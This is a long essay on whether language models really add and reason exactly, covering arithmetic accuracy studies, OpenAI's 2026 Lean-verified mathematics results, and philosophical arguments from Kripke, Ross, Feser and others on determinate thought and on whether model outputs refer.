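OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models but, like them, was more accurate when the examples and tasks were probable. It also needed fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. They concluded that training for reasoning reduces the effect but might not remove it. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results don't show how large the effect is today.

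### Longer sums

Adding longer numbers is a harder test, because a method that works for two-digit numbers may not work for thirty-digit ones. All the models in Barman and colleagues' experiments did worse as the numbers got longer, but they seem to have failed in different ways.

Even someone who adds properly should get long sums wrong more often than short ones. If the chance of a slip is the same in every column, multiplying the number of columns by seven raises the accuracy to the seventh power. Qwen3-32B scored 90% on five-digit sums, so its predicted accuracy on 35-digit sums is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, which is not far above the 39% it achieved. This is roughly the result to expect from a system that repeats one procedure and makes a mistake in 2% to 3% of columns, though it isn't proof, since Qwen's written steps were often faulty even when its answer was right. The same calculation gives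 about 25% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so its score of zero must have a cause other than accumulated slips.

The models that Barman and colleagues trained themselves broke down more sharply. Lucie-7B went from almost perfect to mostly wrong when the numbers were just one or two digits longer than the 30 digits it had trained on. A constant rate of slips can't produce such a sudden drop. Lucie had learned something that matches addition only over a certain range.

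The evidence for addition is strongest for the small modular network and the six-digit network of Quirke and colleagues, within the range of numbers they were built for. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an exact last-digit table with an estimate of the sum's size, which works as well as addition for two-digit numbers. GPT-J seems to add poorly rather than estimate, because its mistakes cluster at 10. Lucie-7B beyond 30 digits is the clearest case of an approximation that fails. None of these studies examined the best models of 2026 in comparable detail.

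### Calculators, code and competition problems

Instead of adding inside their own networks, many current systems can write a line of code such as "7643 + 8978", have an ordinary program run it and continue from the result. A language such as Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly, as long as the computer has enough memory. The model still has to run code when a sum is needed and copy the digits correctly. If it copied each digit with 99.99% reliability, it would copy two 35-digit numbers without a mistake about 99.3% of the time.

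The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, sees this as a concession. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* (2025) quotes his view that models increasingly rely on tools like these to get around the limits of pure language models. He is probably right about long sums, though people also use calculators for those. But the same article reports OpenAI's claim that an experimental model scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, without code, mathematical software or internet access. Three former winners of the competition graded its written proofs. The company ran this test itself, but the result suggests that a model can sustain a long exact argument without handing parts of it to another program.

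Tests with known answers have since become less useful for the strongest models. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, the best-known set of very hard problems, and that this became public only after the company announced a record score. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI said in October 2026 that performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, so it had expanded its evaluations by giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems.

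### Open problems in 2026

Open problems have no known solutions to check answers against. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

By August, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented solutions from an early version of its model Astra to ten problems, each unsolved for at least a decade. To reduce the need for experts, the company published the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof can leave a gap by using the word "sorry", and Quartz reported that the word didn't appear in the published proofs. OpenAI said that the model had generated the mathematical arguments, and that the company's staff had helped to prepare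 the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each solution below $2,000, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

OpenAI claimed further results on decades-old problems when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

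On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Nearly all of them came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The company published the results it judged significant enough, International Business Times Australia reports, so dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate.

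Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) explains that only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. An independent group of mathematicians had advised the company on the release, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that this is not an endorsement of the proofs. Mathematicians will need months or years to judge the more ambitious claims.

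### An uncertain proposer and an exact checker

Where a Lean proof exists, nobody has to trust the model. A proof in Lean begins with exact definitions, and each line must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 from the two rules for addition works this way. No sequence of permitted steps leads to 1 + 1 = 3, so Lean rejects any attempt to prove it, however plausible the attempt sounds.

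Suppose that a model's attempts at some proof are right only 1% of the time, and that each attempt is independent of the others. After 500 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Almost all of the attempts are wrong, but Lean discards those, so any proof it accepts is valid. The model's uncertainty affects whether a proof is found and how much computing that takes, but it doesn't make an accepted proof any less certain. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues recommend formal proofs for this reason in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, as a way to use language models that are good at mathematics but unreliable. A checker that rewards correct sums in training works the same way, except that its verdicts also change the model.

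The guarantee that a proof is correct comes entirely from Lean, an ordinary program that learned nothing from data. A model typing symbols at random would eventually produce a proof that Lean accepts, so passing Lean's check does not by itself show that a model grasped anything.

How often the proposals pass is better evidence. Random typing would practically never produce a long valid proof. A system working without feedback would need to get each step right about 99.93% of the time to write a correct 1,000-step proof half the time. Feedback from the checker makes this easier, and people helped to formalise the August proofs, so the model's reliability can't be inferred directly from the published results. But a checker only accepts or rejects what it receives, so the idea behind the proof has to come from somewhere else. OpenAI says it came from the model.

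Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new or interesting, or whether its formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind. If someone wrote a definition slightly wrong, Lean could certify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. To rule this out, someone who understands both the formal statement and the original question has to compare them.

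## The argument that exact thought cannot be physical

Kripke's sceptic concluded that nothing settles whether a person means addition by "plus". The American philosopher James Ross used the same kind of example in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) to argue that people really do add, that no purely physical thing can, and that some human thinking is therefore not wholly physical. If he was right, premise 3 is too narrow, because nothing purely physical could amount to what is exact, whether or not it involves probability.

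Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, condenses the argument to three lines:

- All formal thinking is determinate.
- No physical process is determinate.
- So no formal thinking is a physical process.

"Formal thinking" here means mathematics and logic. "Determinate" again means having a settled meaning, which has nothing to do with causes. A clockwork adding machine could be indeterminate in this sense even if its every movement follows from the one before. Ross denied that thinking is nothing more than brain activity, but he didn't deny that it needs a brain.

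### One definite form

Someone who works out that 4 times 4 is 16 may be squaring 4 or quadrupling it, since both give the same answer. With 5, though, squaring gives 25 and quadrupling gives 20. According to Ross, a person who squares 4 is already doing something that would give the right result for every other number, even if they never get to those numbers. Making a slip or running out of time doesn't change what they were doing.

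Ross holds that a function is more than a list of inputs and outputs. He imagines a device that fetches each answer from an address and hands it over in a sealed envelope. The device could give the same outputs as addition without adding the numbers.

Ross's other main example is modus ponens, the rule that lets anyone who accepts "if P then Q" and "P" conclude "Q". The rule is valid because no argument of this form leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Ross says that a person would not be reasoning validly if nothing settled whether they were using modus ponens or some unreliable rule that had given the same conclusions so far.

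### Why more cases do not help

Ross then applies functions like quus to machines. One such function gives x + y if y is below 10⁴⁰ years and x + y + 1 otherwise, so it would differ from addition only beyond the expected life of the universe. Whatever a machine does, its outputs also fit some rival function of this kind. Even infinitely many outputs would not settle which function it computes, because two functions can agree on every even number and differ on the odd ones. Only the complete set of possible cases would rule out every rival, and a machine cannot do everything it does and also everything it might have done instead.

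Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by how it connects inputs, outputs and other states, not by what it is made of. Ross agrees that addition can't be the turning of gears, since an electronic calculator has none. But he argues that many incompatible functions link the same series of physical states equally well, so the states don't determine which function the machine carries out. Kripke took this to mean that there is no fact about which one it carries out. Ross writes that "the machine adds the way puppets walk," and thinks Kripke should have concluded that it carries out none of them, since adding excludes doing anything incompatible with adding.

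However, there can be a fact about which answer a machine would give even if it never gives it. In the small modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the parameters determine the output for every possible problem, including those nobody ever runs. Ross points out that a machine could always repeat its sums, so someone could define a rival function that matches the network's answers until next year and differs afterwards. But the network would give the rival function's answers only if something physical changed next year. The argument is stronger for addition of numbers of any size, because a machine's dispositions are finite.

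### A wire that carries ten pulses

Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, defends a similar argument with a much simpler machine, a wire that receives electrical pulses at one end and delivers the same number at the other. The computer scientist Edward Stabler had used the wire as an example against Kripke, claiming that it computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given.

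Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses and delivers none if it receives more. He defines "quidentity" as the function that returns any number up to ten unchanged and returns 0 for any higher number. People on Earth might call the wire a limited device for computing identity. On an imaginary planet where quidentity is the normal rule, people would say the same wire works perfectly. Physical facts such as the condition of the copper may explain why eleven pulses don't get through, but they don't determine whether this is a mistake.

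He argues that if the physical facts alone made the wire follow a rule, they would make it follow both rules at once, which is contradictory. He extends this argument to every physical mechanism, including living ones. Since people evidently follow logical and mathematical rules, he concludes that they have abilities that matter lacks.

The contradiction doesn't follow, however. Identity and quidentity are the same up to ten pulses, and the wire carries out the part they share. The physical facts don't settle how the rule extends beyond that, but this doesn't mean the wire follows both extensions. Brains also have limits, so the conclusion depends on the claim that people follow rules whose application is settled far beyond what their brains could handle.

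### Whether people only simulate adding

Someone could accept that physical processes are indeterminate and say that people only approximate addition, just as a drawn triangle only approximates a perfect one. Ross calls the cost of this reply "astronomical". In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) names Daniel Dennett and Bernard Williams among the philosophers who essentially accept the reply, and develops Ross's case against them.

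Ross says it is implausible that nobody has ever added two numbers, and that this claim is hard to reconcile with the existence of mathematics and logic, on which natural science depends. If people never really use modus ponens or any other valid form, none of their arguments is valid, including the arguments for indeterminate thought. And to deny that people add, one must grasp what adding is, which Ross holds already requires a thought as definite as the ones in dispute.

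The last point is a good objection to anyone who defines addition precisely and then says that people only do something similar. A more consistent sceptic would say that the word "addition" is no more determinate than any other. Ross replies that it then becomes unclear whether the sceptic even disagrees with him. This is a serious weakness in the sceptic's theory, but it doesn't make the theory contradictory.

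The loss of valid reasoning would also be smaller than Ross suggests. Suppose a woman's dispositions match modus ponens for every argument short enough for her to follow, but nothing settles what her rule implies for sentences that would take longer than the age of the universe to say. Her rule will still never lead her from true premises to a false conclusion, because the only cases without a guarantee are ones that can never arise.

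The argument from self-defeat gives some reason to think that at least some thoughts have determinate content. It doesn't show what makes them determinate, so it can't by itself rule out a physical explanation.

### Concepts and mental pictures

Kripke's argument seems to threaten Ross's position as much as it supports it, because the sceptic also said that mental images and feelings fail to fix a meaning. Feser answers that Ross belonged to the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, which treats images and sensations as bodily and only the grasp of concepts as immaterial.

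He illustrates the difference with an example from the logician Celestine Bittle. Nobody can picture 5,000,000 trees differently from 4,999,999, but the two numbers are equally easy to understand. Descartes used the chiliagon, a figure with 1,000 sides. The sides of a regular chiliagon that just fits inside a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres are never more than about half a thousandth of a millimetre from the circle. A picture of it looks like a circle, yet someone thinking about it knows that it has 1,000 sides and not 1,002.

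These examples show that concepts are not pictures, but they leave open whether concepts are physical, since a computer can distinguish the two numbers of trees with 23 binary digits and no picture. Feser answers that symbols are even less determinate than pictures. A picture of a man at least resembles a man, but nothing about the shape of the word "law" connects it with law. The issue is therefore what gives a symbol its meaning, and the vagueness of mental pictures has little bearing on that.

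A materialist might say that a symbol in the brain stands for whatever regularly causes it. Following the philosopher John Haldane, Feser objects that every triangle (a figure with three angles) is also a trilateral (a figure with three sides), so the same figures would cause the symbols for both, though the concepts differ. This counts against theories that define a symbol's meaning only by its causes. But a device that counts corners and one that counts edges accept the same figures by different steps, and a physical theory could use those steps to distinguish the concepts.

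### Exact thoughts and thoughts about exact things

Robert Pasnau, a historian of medieval philosophy, accused Aquinas of committing a "content fallacy" by confusing what a thought is about with what the thought is like. Someone who thinks about a red sports car doesn't have a red thought, and a thought about an exact, immaterial function need not be immaterial either.

Feser replies that neither Aquinas nor Ross needs this inference. On his reading, Ross argues that functions are determinate, that anything determinate is immaterial, and that thoughts are determinate too. The reasoning is valid only if "determinate" means the same for functions and for thoughts. Feser later defines something as determinate if it has one meaning and not another. Addition is a function and doesn't mean anything, so it can't be determinate in that sense.

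Ross can avoid the difficulty by leaving out functions and claiming only that some thoughts have a settled meaning and nothing physical does. He then doesn't commit Pasnau's fallacy, but his argument depends entirely on whether physical facts can settle a meaning.

### Circuits, maps and surroundings

Peter Dillard challenged Ross on this point in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011). According to Feser, one of his examples was that electronic circuits differ in a perfectly definite way in the logical operation they perform. A simple circuit might behave like this:

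| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low voltage | low voltage | low voltage |
| low voltage | high voltage | low voltage |
| high voltage | low voltage | low voltage |
| high voltage | high voltage | high voltage |

Following Kripke, Feser objects that the circuit's physical properties don't show whether it is performing an operation or malfunctioning. Another difficulty is that the table fits two operations. If high voltage stands for "true", the circuit is an AND gate, whose output is true only when both inputs are. If low voltage stands for "true", the same circuit is an OR gate, whose output is true when at least one input is.

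Brian Leftow suggested that the brain together with its surroundings might settle what the brain alone leaves open. His suggestion works for the circuit. Suppose each input goes high when a safety guard is shut, and a high output starts a saw. The saw then runs when both guards are shut (the AND reading) and stops when either is open (the OR reading). These descriptions are equivalent, so the two readings no longer conflict.

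Feser replies that Quine's argument about translation already took the surroundings into account. He adds that even if we treated the brain and the rest of the universe as one large machine, nothing physical would show whether its next output was a sum or a malfunction. He is right that the surroundings don't settle what happens with numbers too large for anything to process, but they can settle more than the circuit alone does.

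He also doubts that evolution supplies a standard of correctness. In an example from Hilary Putnam, a dog has a brain state that evolved because it helps dogs get meat. A vegetable substitute that looked, smelled and tasted the same would satisfy and nourish the dog just as well, so nothing makes the state about meat in particular. This is plausible for the dog, but people can read the label or test the protein, and each additional way of telling the two apart rules out some interpretations.

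Feser gives a similar reply to Paul Churchland, whose *Plato's Camera* describes the brain as containing something like maps of the world. He points out that nothing in the lines of a road map makes an inch stand for one mile rather than ten, and that a printed scale would only add more symbols to interpret. But if a robot reliably reaches its destinations by driving a mile for every inch on its map, that is a good reason to say that an inch stands for a mile.

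### Cells that might be doing something else

Dillard returned to the argument in 2014 with an example from biology. In mitosis, a cell divides into two cells with the same chromosomes. He invented "schmitosis", which matches mitosis for an enormous number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions. But biologists rightly say that cells undergo mitosis, and nobody concludes that mitosis must be immaterial. Perhaps thinking, too, is physical and determinate, even if nobody can work out its content from the lower-level physical facts.

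In his 2017 reply, Feser says the comparison fails because thought has meaning and mitosis doesn't. The distinction is fair, but it changes Ross's argument. Ross said that any physical process fits incompatible functions equally well, and used a falling body as an example. He accepted that benzene rings and other natural structures are real, on the grounds that they are not pure functions. But if a strange alternative such as schmitosis doesn't make a cell's behaviour indeterminate, then quus alone doesn't make a machine's behaviour indeterminate either. Ross needs a separate reason to think that physical facts can't fix meanings.

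In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) offers such a reason but draws a more cautious conclusion. He starts from Scott Soames's objection that Kripke used "determine" in two senses. Nobody can deduce what a person means by "plus" from physical facts by reasoning alone, but it doesn't follow that two physically identical people could mean different things. Likewise, nobody could have discovered that water is H₂O by analysing the word "water".

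Boghossian argues that even this weaker kind of dependence leaves meaning indeterminate. One of his arguments is that what people mean by "+" helps explain why they are disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57. Nothing can explain itself, so meaning addition can't be the same thing as having that disposition. This is a good objection to identifying the two, but it doesn't rule out a deeper physical organisation that explains the disposition and fixes the meaning. In any case, Boghossian claims only that meaning is indeterminate if naturalistic facts alone fix it. Anyone who uses this claim to argue for an immaterial mind must also show that meaning is determinate.

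### Odd looks as a test

Dillard also suggested that people can count someone as adding if the person's answers don't provoke "bizarreness reactions", such as blank stares. This is a version of the view that determinacy comes from shared practice.

Feser's counterexamples come from teaching logic. Beginners find the argument "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; therefore the sky is blue" bizarre, but it is valid. Many of them accept the argument "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; therefore it is raining", which is invalid because someone may have washed the street. A stare also needs interpretation as much as a word does.

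First reactions are therefore a poor test, but they are only part of a practice. The same students can learn to construct a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, and then correct themselves and one another. This gives a community a better standard than surprise, though it still doesn't cover numbers that no community could add.

### What an immaterial mind would add

The physicist Robert Oerter objected that Ross's reasoning would apply as much to Hilda, an imaginary woman who can add, as to a machine. Feser (2013), in *can machines beg question*, reports the charge that Ross is inconsistent because he applies it only to the machine. But Ross also applies it to Hilda's body. Since he is certain that people add, he concludes that she is more than a body.

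The harder problem is how anything immaterial would make thought determinate. Kripke objected to treating meaning as a basic fact because a finite mind could hardly contain infinitely many answers, and the same objection applies to a finite soul. In his longer paper, Feser replies that Kripke wrongly imagines a mental state to which someone has to attach a meaning. Feser instead treats a concept as what the scholastics called a formal sign, which is nothing apart from what it means. Smoke is not a formal sign of fire, because it is also a cloud of particles. If every sign needed another sign to interpret it, interpretation would never end, so Feser concludes that some signs must simply be their meanings.

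Feser is right that interpretation has to stop somewhere, but it might stop with a trained way of acting, as when someone who sees two digits just writes down their sum. Calling the last step immaterial doesn't explain how it excludes quus. It does so because Feser defines a formal sign as something that could not have had another meaning. A materialist could say the same of some state of a living body, but would also have to explain how that state excludes quus.

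### Seeing that something must be so

Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, makes a related argument about language models. He accepts that a model can pick up modus ponens from its training text. But he says people can see why the rule must hold, whereas a model only finds responses that are probable given its training. If it had been trained on carefully chosen fallacies, he argues, it would have learned to conclude from wet streets that it must be raining. A logic student who has followed the proof of modus ponens would still accept the rule after months of bad arguments, but a model retrained on such arguments would lose it.

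The comparison isn't quite fair, because retraining directly changes the model's parameters, which is closer to altering the student's brain than to arguing with her. Brain damage can also destroy a person's ability to reason, as Feser accepts. Bad teaching can mislead people too, and some never learn to recognise the fallacy about the wet streets.

Menuge's more general point is that experience can only show that a rule has worked so far, not that it holds in every possible case. Students, he says, can see that it must hold, although they too have met only finitely many examples. Yet a finite check can establish a rule for infinitely many cases:

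| P | Q | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

These four rows cover every pair of statements that are each either true or false. "P" and "if P then Q" are both true only in the top row, where Q is also true, so modus ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. "Q" and "if P then Q" are also both true in a row where P is false, so P doesn't follow from them. This justification doesn't depend on how often anyone has used either rule. A program can check the table, and a trained model can produce it.

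Menuge could reply that neither sees why the four rows are enough. That would be a claim about understanding, and learning from a limited number of examples doesn't show that a system lacks understanding. He also argues that propositions exist outside space and time, so physical systems can't interact with them, whereas the soul perceives them without the senses. But something outside space and time can't be expected to act on a soul either. Menuge doesn't explain how this perception works, so he gives no clear reason to think a soul would be better placed than a brain.

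### Calculators, proof checkers and brains

Ross's examples of machines that cannot add are adding machines, hand calculators and ordinary computers. None of them learned from data or needs random choices. The same is true of the proof checker Lean, which doesn't really use modus ponens if Ross is right. Its verdicts would be just as reliable, since he accepts that machines can get the right results more reliably than people do.

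The argument therefore doesn't depend on probability. Rounding a model's output of 0.973 up to 1 would not bring the model any closer to adding in Ross's sense, and a calculator would be no closer either. A critic can't use the argument to show that ordinary programs grasp exact meanings while trained models don't.

A brain, considered only as a physical organ, is in the same position. Menuge explicitly includes brains among the "adaptive physical systems" that he thinks can't recognise necessary truths. Anyone who accepts either argument has to say that people grasp "two" through something other than neural activity. Anyone who thinks the brain is enough to grasp exact meanings has to reject a step in each argument, and then needs a different reason to deny that trained models can do the same.

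Ross also assumes that computers are entirely physical. His argument shows at most that a purely physical process can't be exact thought. It doesn't settle which physical systems also have something immaterial. Feser distinguishes living things, whose parts form a natural unity, from artefacts, whose functions are imposed by their makers. This distinction might explain why a brain could take part in thinking and a computer couldn't, but it doesn't follow from the quus example.

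## Whether words in a model's output refer

Even if a network gets a sum right, the "95" it produces may not stand for a number. The same doubt applies to every other word, because a language model learns from text, which contains the word "coconut" but not the fruit itself.

### A dictionary and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), long before today's language models. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never gets to the things they stand for. Harnad thought that some symbols need a direct link to the senses and that the rest can get their meaning from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

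Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their story, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It never goes on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. This works well for small talk. Then the other islander reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what any of these words refer to.

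Bender and Koller tried a similar message about a bear on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, but their argument doesn't depend on bad advice, because they held that nothing can learn meaning from form alone. In their view, even an octopus that used "coconut" perfectly would not know what the word meant.

Bender and Koller's octopus argument is about what the octopus knows. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, note that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether such a system could produce meaningful language. To conclude that the octopus's "coconut" refers to nothing, one must also assume that a word refers only if whoever produces it has had their own contact with the thing. That assumption is false for people, who refer to Shakespeare all the time although nobody alive has met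 him.

A word can also refer to something other than what the speaker has in mind. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (Green, 2025) gives the example of a neighbour who points out a "deerhound" that is really a wolfhound. She is referring to the wolfhound, but her word still refers to deerhounds. Most of the debate about language models is about what their words refer to, and leaves open whether a model could refer to anything in the way the neighbour does.

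### Names passed from speaker to speaker

In one of Mandelkern and Linzen's examples, a student named Luke has heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved it, he makes a false claim about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

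Kripke used cases like this in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) to attack the older view that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker has in mind. On his account, a name gets its reference when someone gives it to a person or thing, as parents do with a baby. Other people who hear the name can pass it on and use it to refer to its bearer, even if they couldn't tell that person from somebody else.

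Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of things. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had used it for. Speakers can also rely on experts to determine what a word refers to. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches is still mistaken if they point at an elm and say "This is a beech", because "beech" refers to beeches even when they use it.

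Philosophers call this view externalism, because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head. It also explains why some patterns that look like sentences refer to nothing. If ants crawling in the sand happened to trace the sentence about Peano, no chain would connect the pattern to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model is more like Luke or more like the ants. They agree that form alone does not determine reference. But a model trained on Luke's article gets the word "Peano" with the same history it has for Luke, and that history can determine what the word refers to even for someone who knows nothing about the history.

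They don't claim that this settles the matter, because a model would also have to belong to the community that passes the word on, at least in the sense that matters for reference. They count models' apparently ordinary interactions with people as evidence of membership. Membership might also require an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They leave open whether models can have such an intention, but warn against expecting more of a model than of a small child, who refers to things without being able to explain what reference is.

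The last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a text screen that he controls with his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most people would accept that his words referred to things he had never seen. Izzy is a good counterexample to the idea that reference requires direct contact, but he is weaker evidence about models, because people readily assume that a person has wishes and intentions.

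### Water or oxygen

Ostertag replied to Mandelkern and Linzen's article in 2025 in the same journal, Computational Linguistics. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that a word's history does not by itself give the word its reference.

Mandelkern and Linzen say "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ because people on Earth used the word around H₂O. Ostertag asks why it doesn't refer to oxygen. Every molecule of water contains an oxygen atom, so oxygen was there whenever people used the word for water, and the word's history connects it to both.

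One might answer that people defer to chemists, who use "water" in their scientific work only for pure H₂O. Ostertag replies that even chemists don't use the word uniformly. A chemist who asks for more warm water for a bath will accept the normal mixture of isotopes, but the same request means something stricter in an experiment where isotopes matter. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could do so without beliefs or intentions.

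Ostertag also points out that Kripke required more than causal history. Someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. A man who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark does not refer to the emperor when he calls the animal.

The oxygen problem shows that a causal history alone is not enough, but it concerns how people first gave "water" its reference. Whatever solved the problem for them, such as an interest in the stuff they drank, had already done so when they wrote the texts that models learn from, so a model doesn't have to solve it again if reference can pass to a model at all. The requirement of an intention is a more serious difficulty because it applies to each new link in the chain. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had such intentions or if reference didn't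 need them, though he has doubts about the first possibility.

### What could replace an intention

Koch (2025) addresses this difficulty in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots*, assuming for the sake of argument that models have no mental states and therefore no intentions.

Koch distinguishes between picking up a name and using it later. People use familiar names automatically, so for later uses it is enough that they don't intend to use the name differently. When a speaker first picks up a name, something has to make their future use continue its existing use. In people, an intention does this. Koch argues that in a language model the training does it, because developers build models to use words in just the same way as the training texts. A model without intentions also can't decide to give a name a new use, as a person might by calling an aardvark Napoleon.

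Mitchell Green replied in the same journal, Philosophy of AI, that "just the same way" is doubtful. People don't seem to learn words by placing them in a vector space according to statistics. They can also look at a beach ball and call it red, which a model without perception can't do.

Green also thinks there is an easier way to reach Koch's conclusion. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as part of a certain vocabulary and grammar, whether or not the speaker understands them. Someone who knows only that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" a verb can say "Mbwa anabweka" and so produce a Swahili sentence about a barking dog. Dust that settled into the shape of that sentence would not contain any words, because the way it settled was not sensitive to grammar. Language models are very sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and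 that the words they produce have their usual meanings.

This argument has the advantage of covering every type of word. Koch discusses only names and words for kinds, but "not", "every" and "two" presumably did not enter the language when someone pointed at a thing and named it.

Koch (2025) replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs* that he never claimed people and models learn words by the same mechanism. On the causal theory, speakers don't need to be able to recognise what they refer to, so the beach ball is no objection either. He then argues that phatic acts need intentions too. If an English speaker coughs and happens to make a noise just like "go", they have not uttered the word. He adds that if he made up a name at random, such as "Buguhajorishka", and somebody happened to have it, he would not have referred to that person, even if his grammar was perfect.

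The made-up name shows that grammar alone can't connect a name with its bearer. But a model's "Obama" comes from texts by people who were referring to Obama. Green's account therefore needs something like Koch's chains, at least for names. The cough is less damaging to the account. Nothing in the cough's production had to do with the word "go", so it differs from a model's output whether or not they also differ in intention. If training can replace an intention for names, as Koch believes, it is hard to see why it couldn't do so for phatic acts.

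In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names*, Wheeler (2025) argues that a model's uses of names don't continue human chains of communication, but that its output can still be meaningful and true because its designers intended it to produce true sentences in answer to questions. Similarly, a thermometer may show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, but its maker intended its figures to stand for temperatures.

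Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, discuss the thermometer and raise a problem. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the same output had meaning only when it came from the second team's model.

### Names that a model invents

Lederman and Mahowald start from the idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, with no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, its words can have only the meaning they inherit from human writers. A photocopy inherits meaning in this way, even if it was made by accident when a page blew into a faulty copier.

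But models mostly produce new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald compare language models with a program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word it copies can refer, but if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by chance. A language model is different because its output depends on whether its training text made sense. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. The words inherit their reference from the training text and the sentence inherits its structure, so even a new and false sentence such as "Plato was born in 1564" can have a meaning.

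Newly invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved with the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used the name for him before. A model could also draw a picture with keyboard characters and name the picture's parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

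If the model has no intentions, someone else's might explain the new reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who gave feedback during fine-tuning, but they think models without such feedback could do the task too. They also consider the developers and the person who wrote the prompt, but two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and a prompt could come from a random process. They find the reader the most promising candidate. However, if a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rains, a listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but it would not be an English word.

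They suggest a simple solution for anyone who accepts interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and intentions if assuming it does explains its behaviour well. For instance, if we assume that a model believes Lu is a professor of French history, we can predict that it will also describe Lu as teaching students and reading French. On this theory, a model could intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre without being conscious or especially intelligent.

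Some cases may have a less demanding explanation. Mathematical proofs, including those that models produce, often introduce new names. If a proof contains the line "Let p be the smallest prime greater than 100", p refers to 101 for the rest of the proof. The other words in the line already have meanings, and "let" has a conventional use that turns a description into a name. A model could inherit those meanings and that convention from its training text. "Marion Starlight" might work in the same way, with the invented biography as the description. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that, on the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention even when a description fixes its reference. New names would then raise the same question as old ones and would not be a separate obstacle.

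### Meaning from the connections between words

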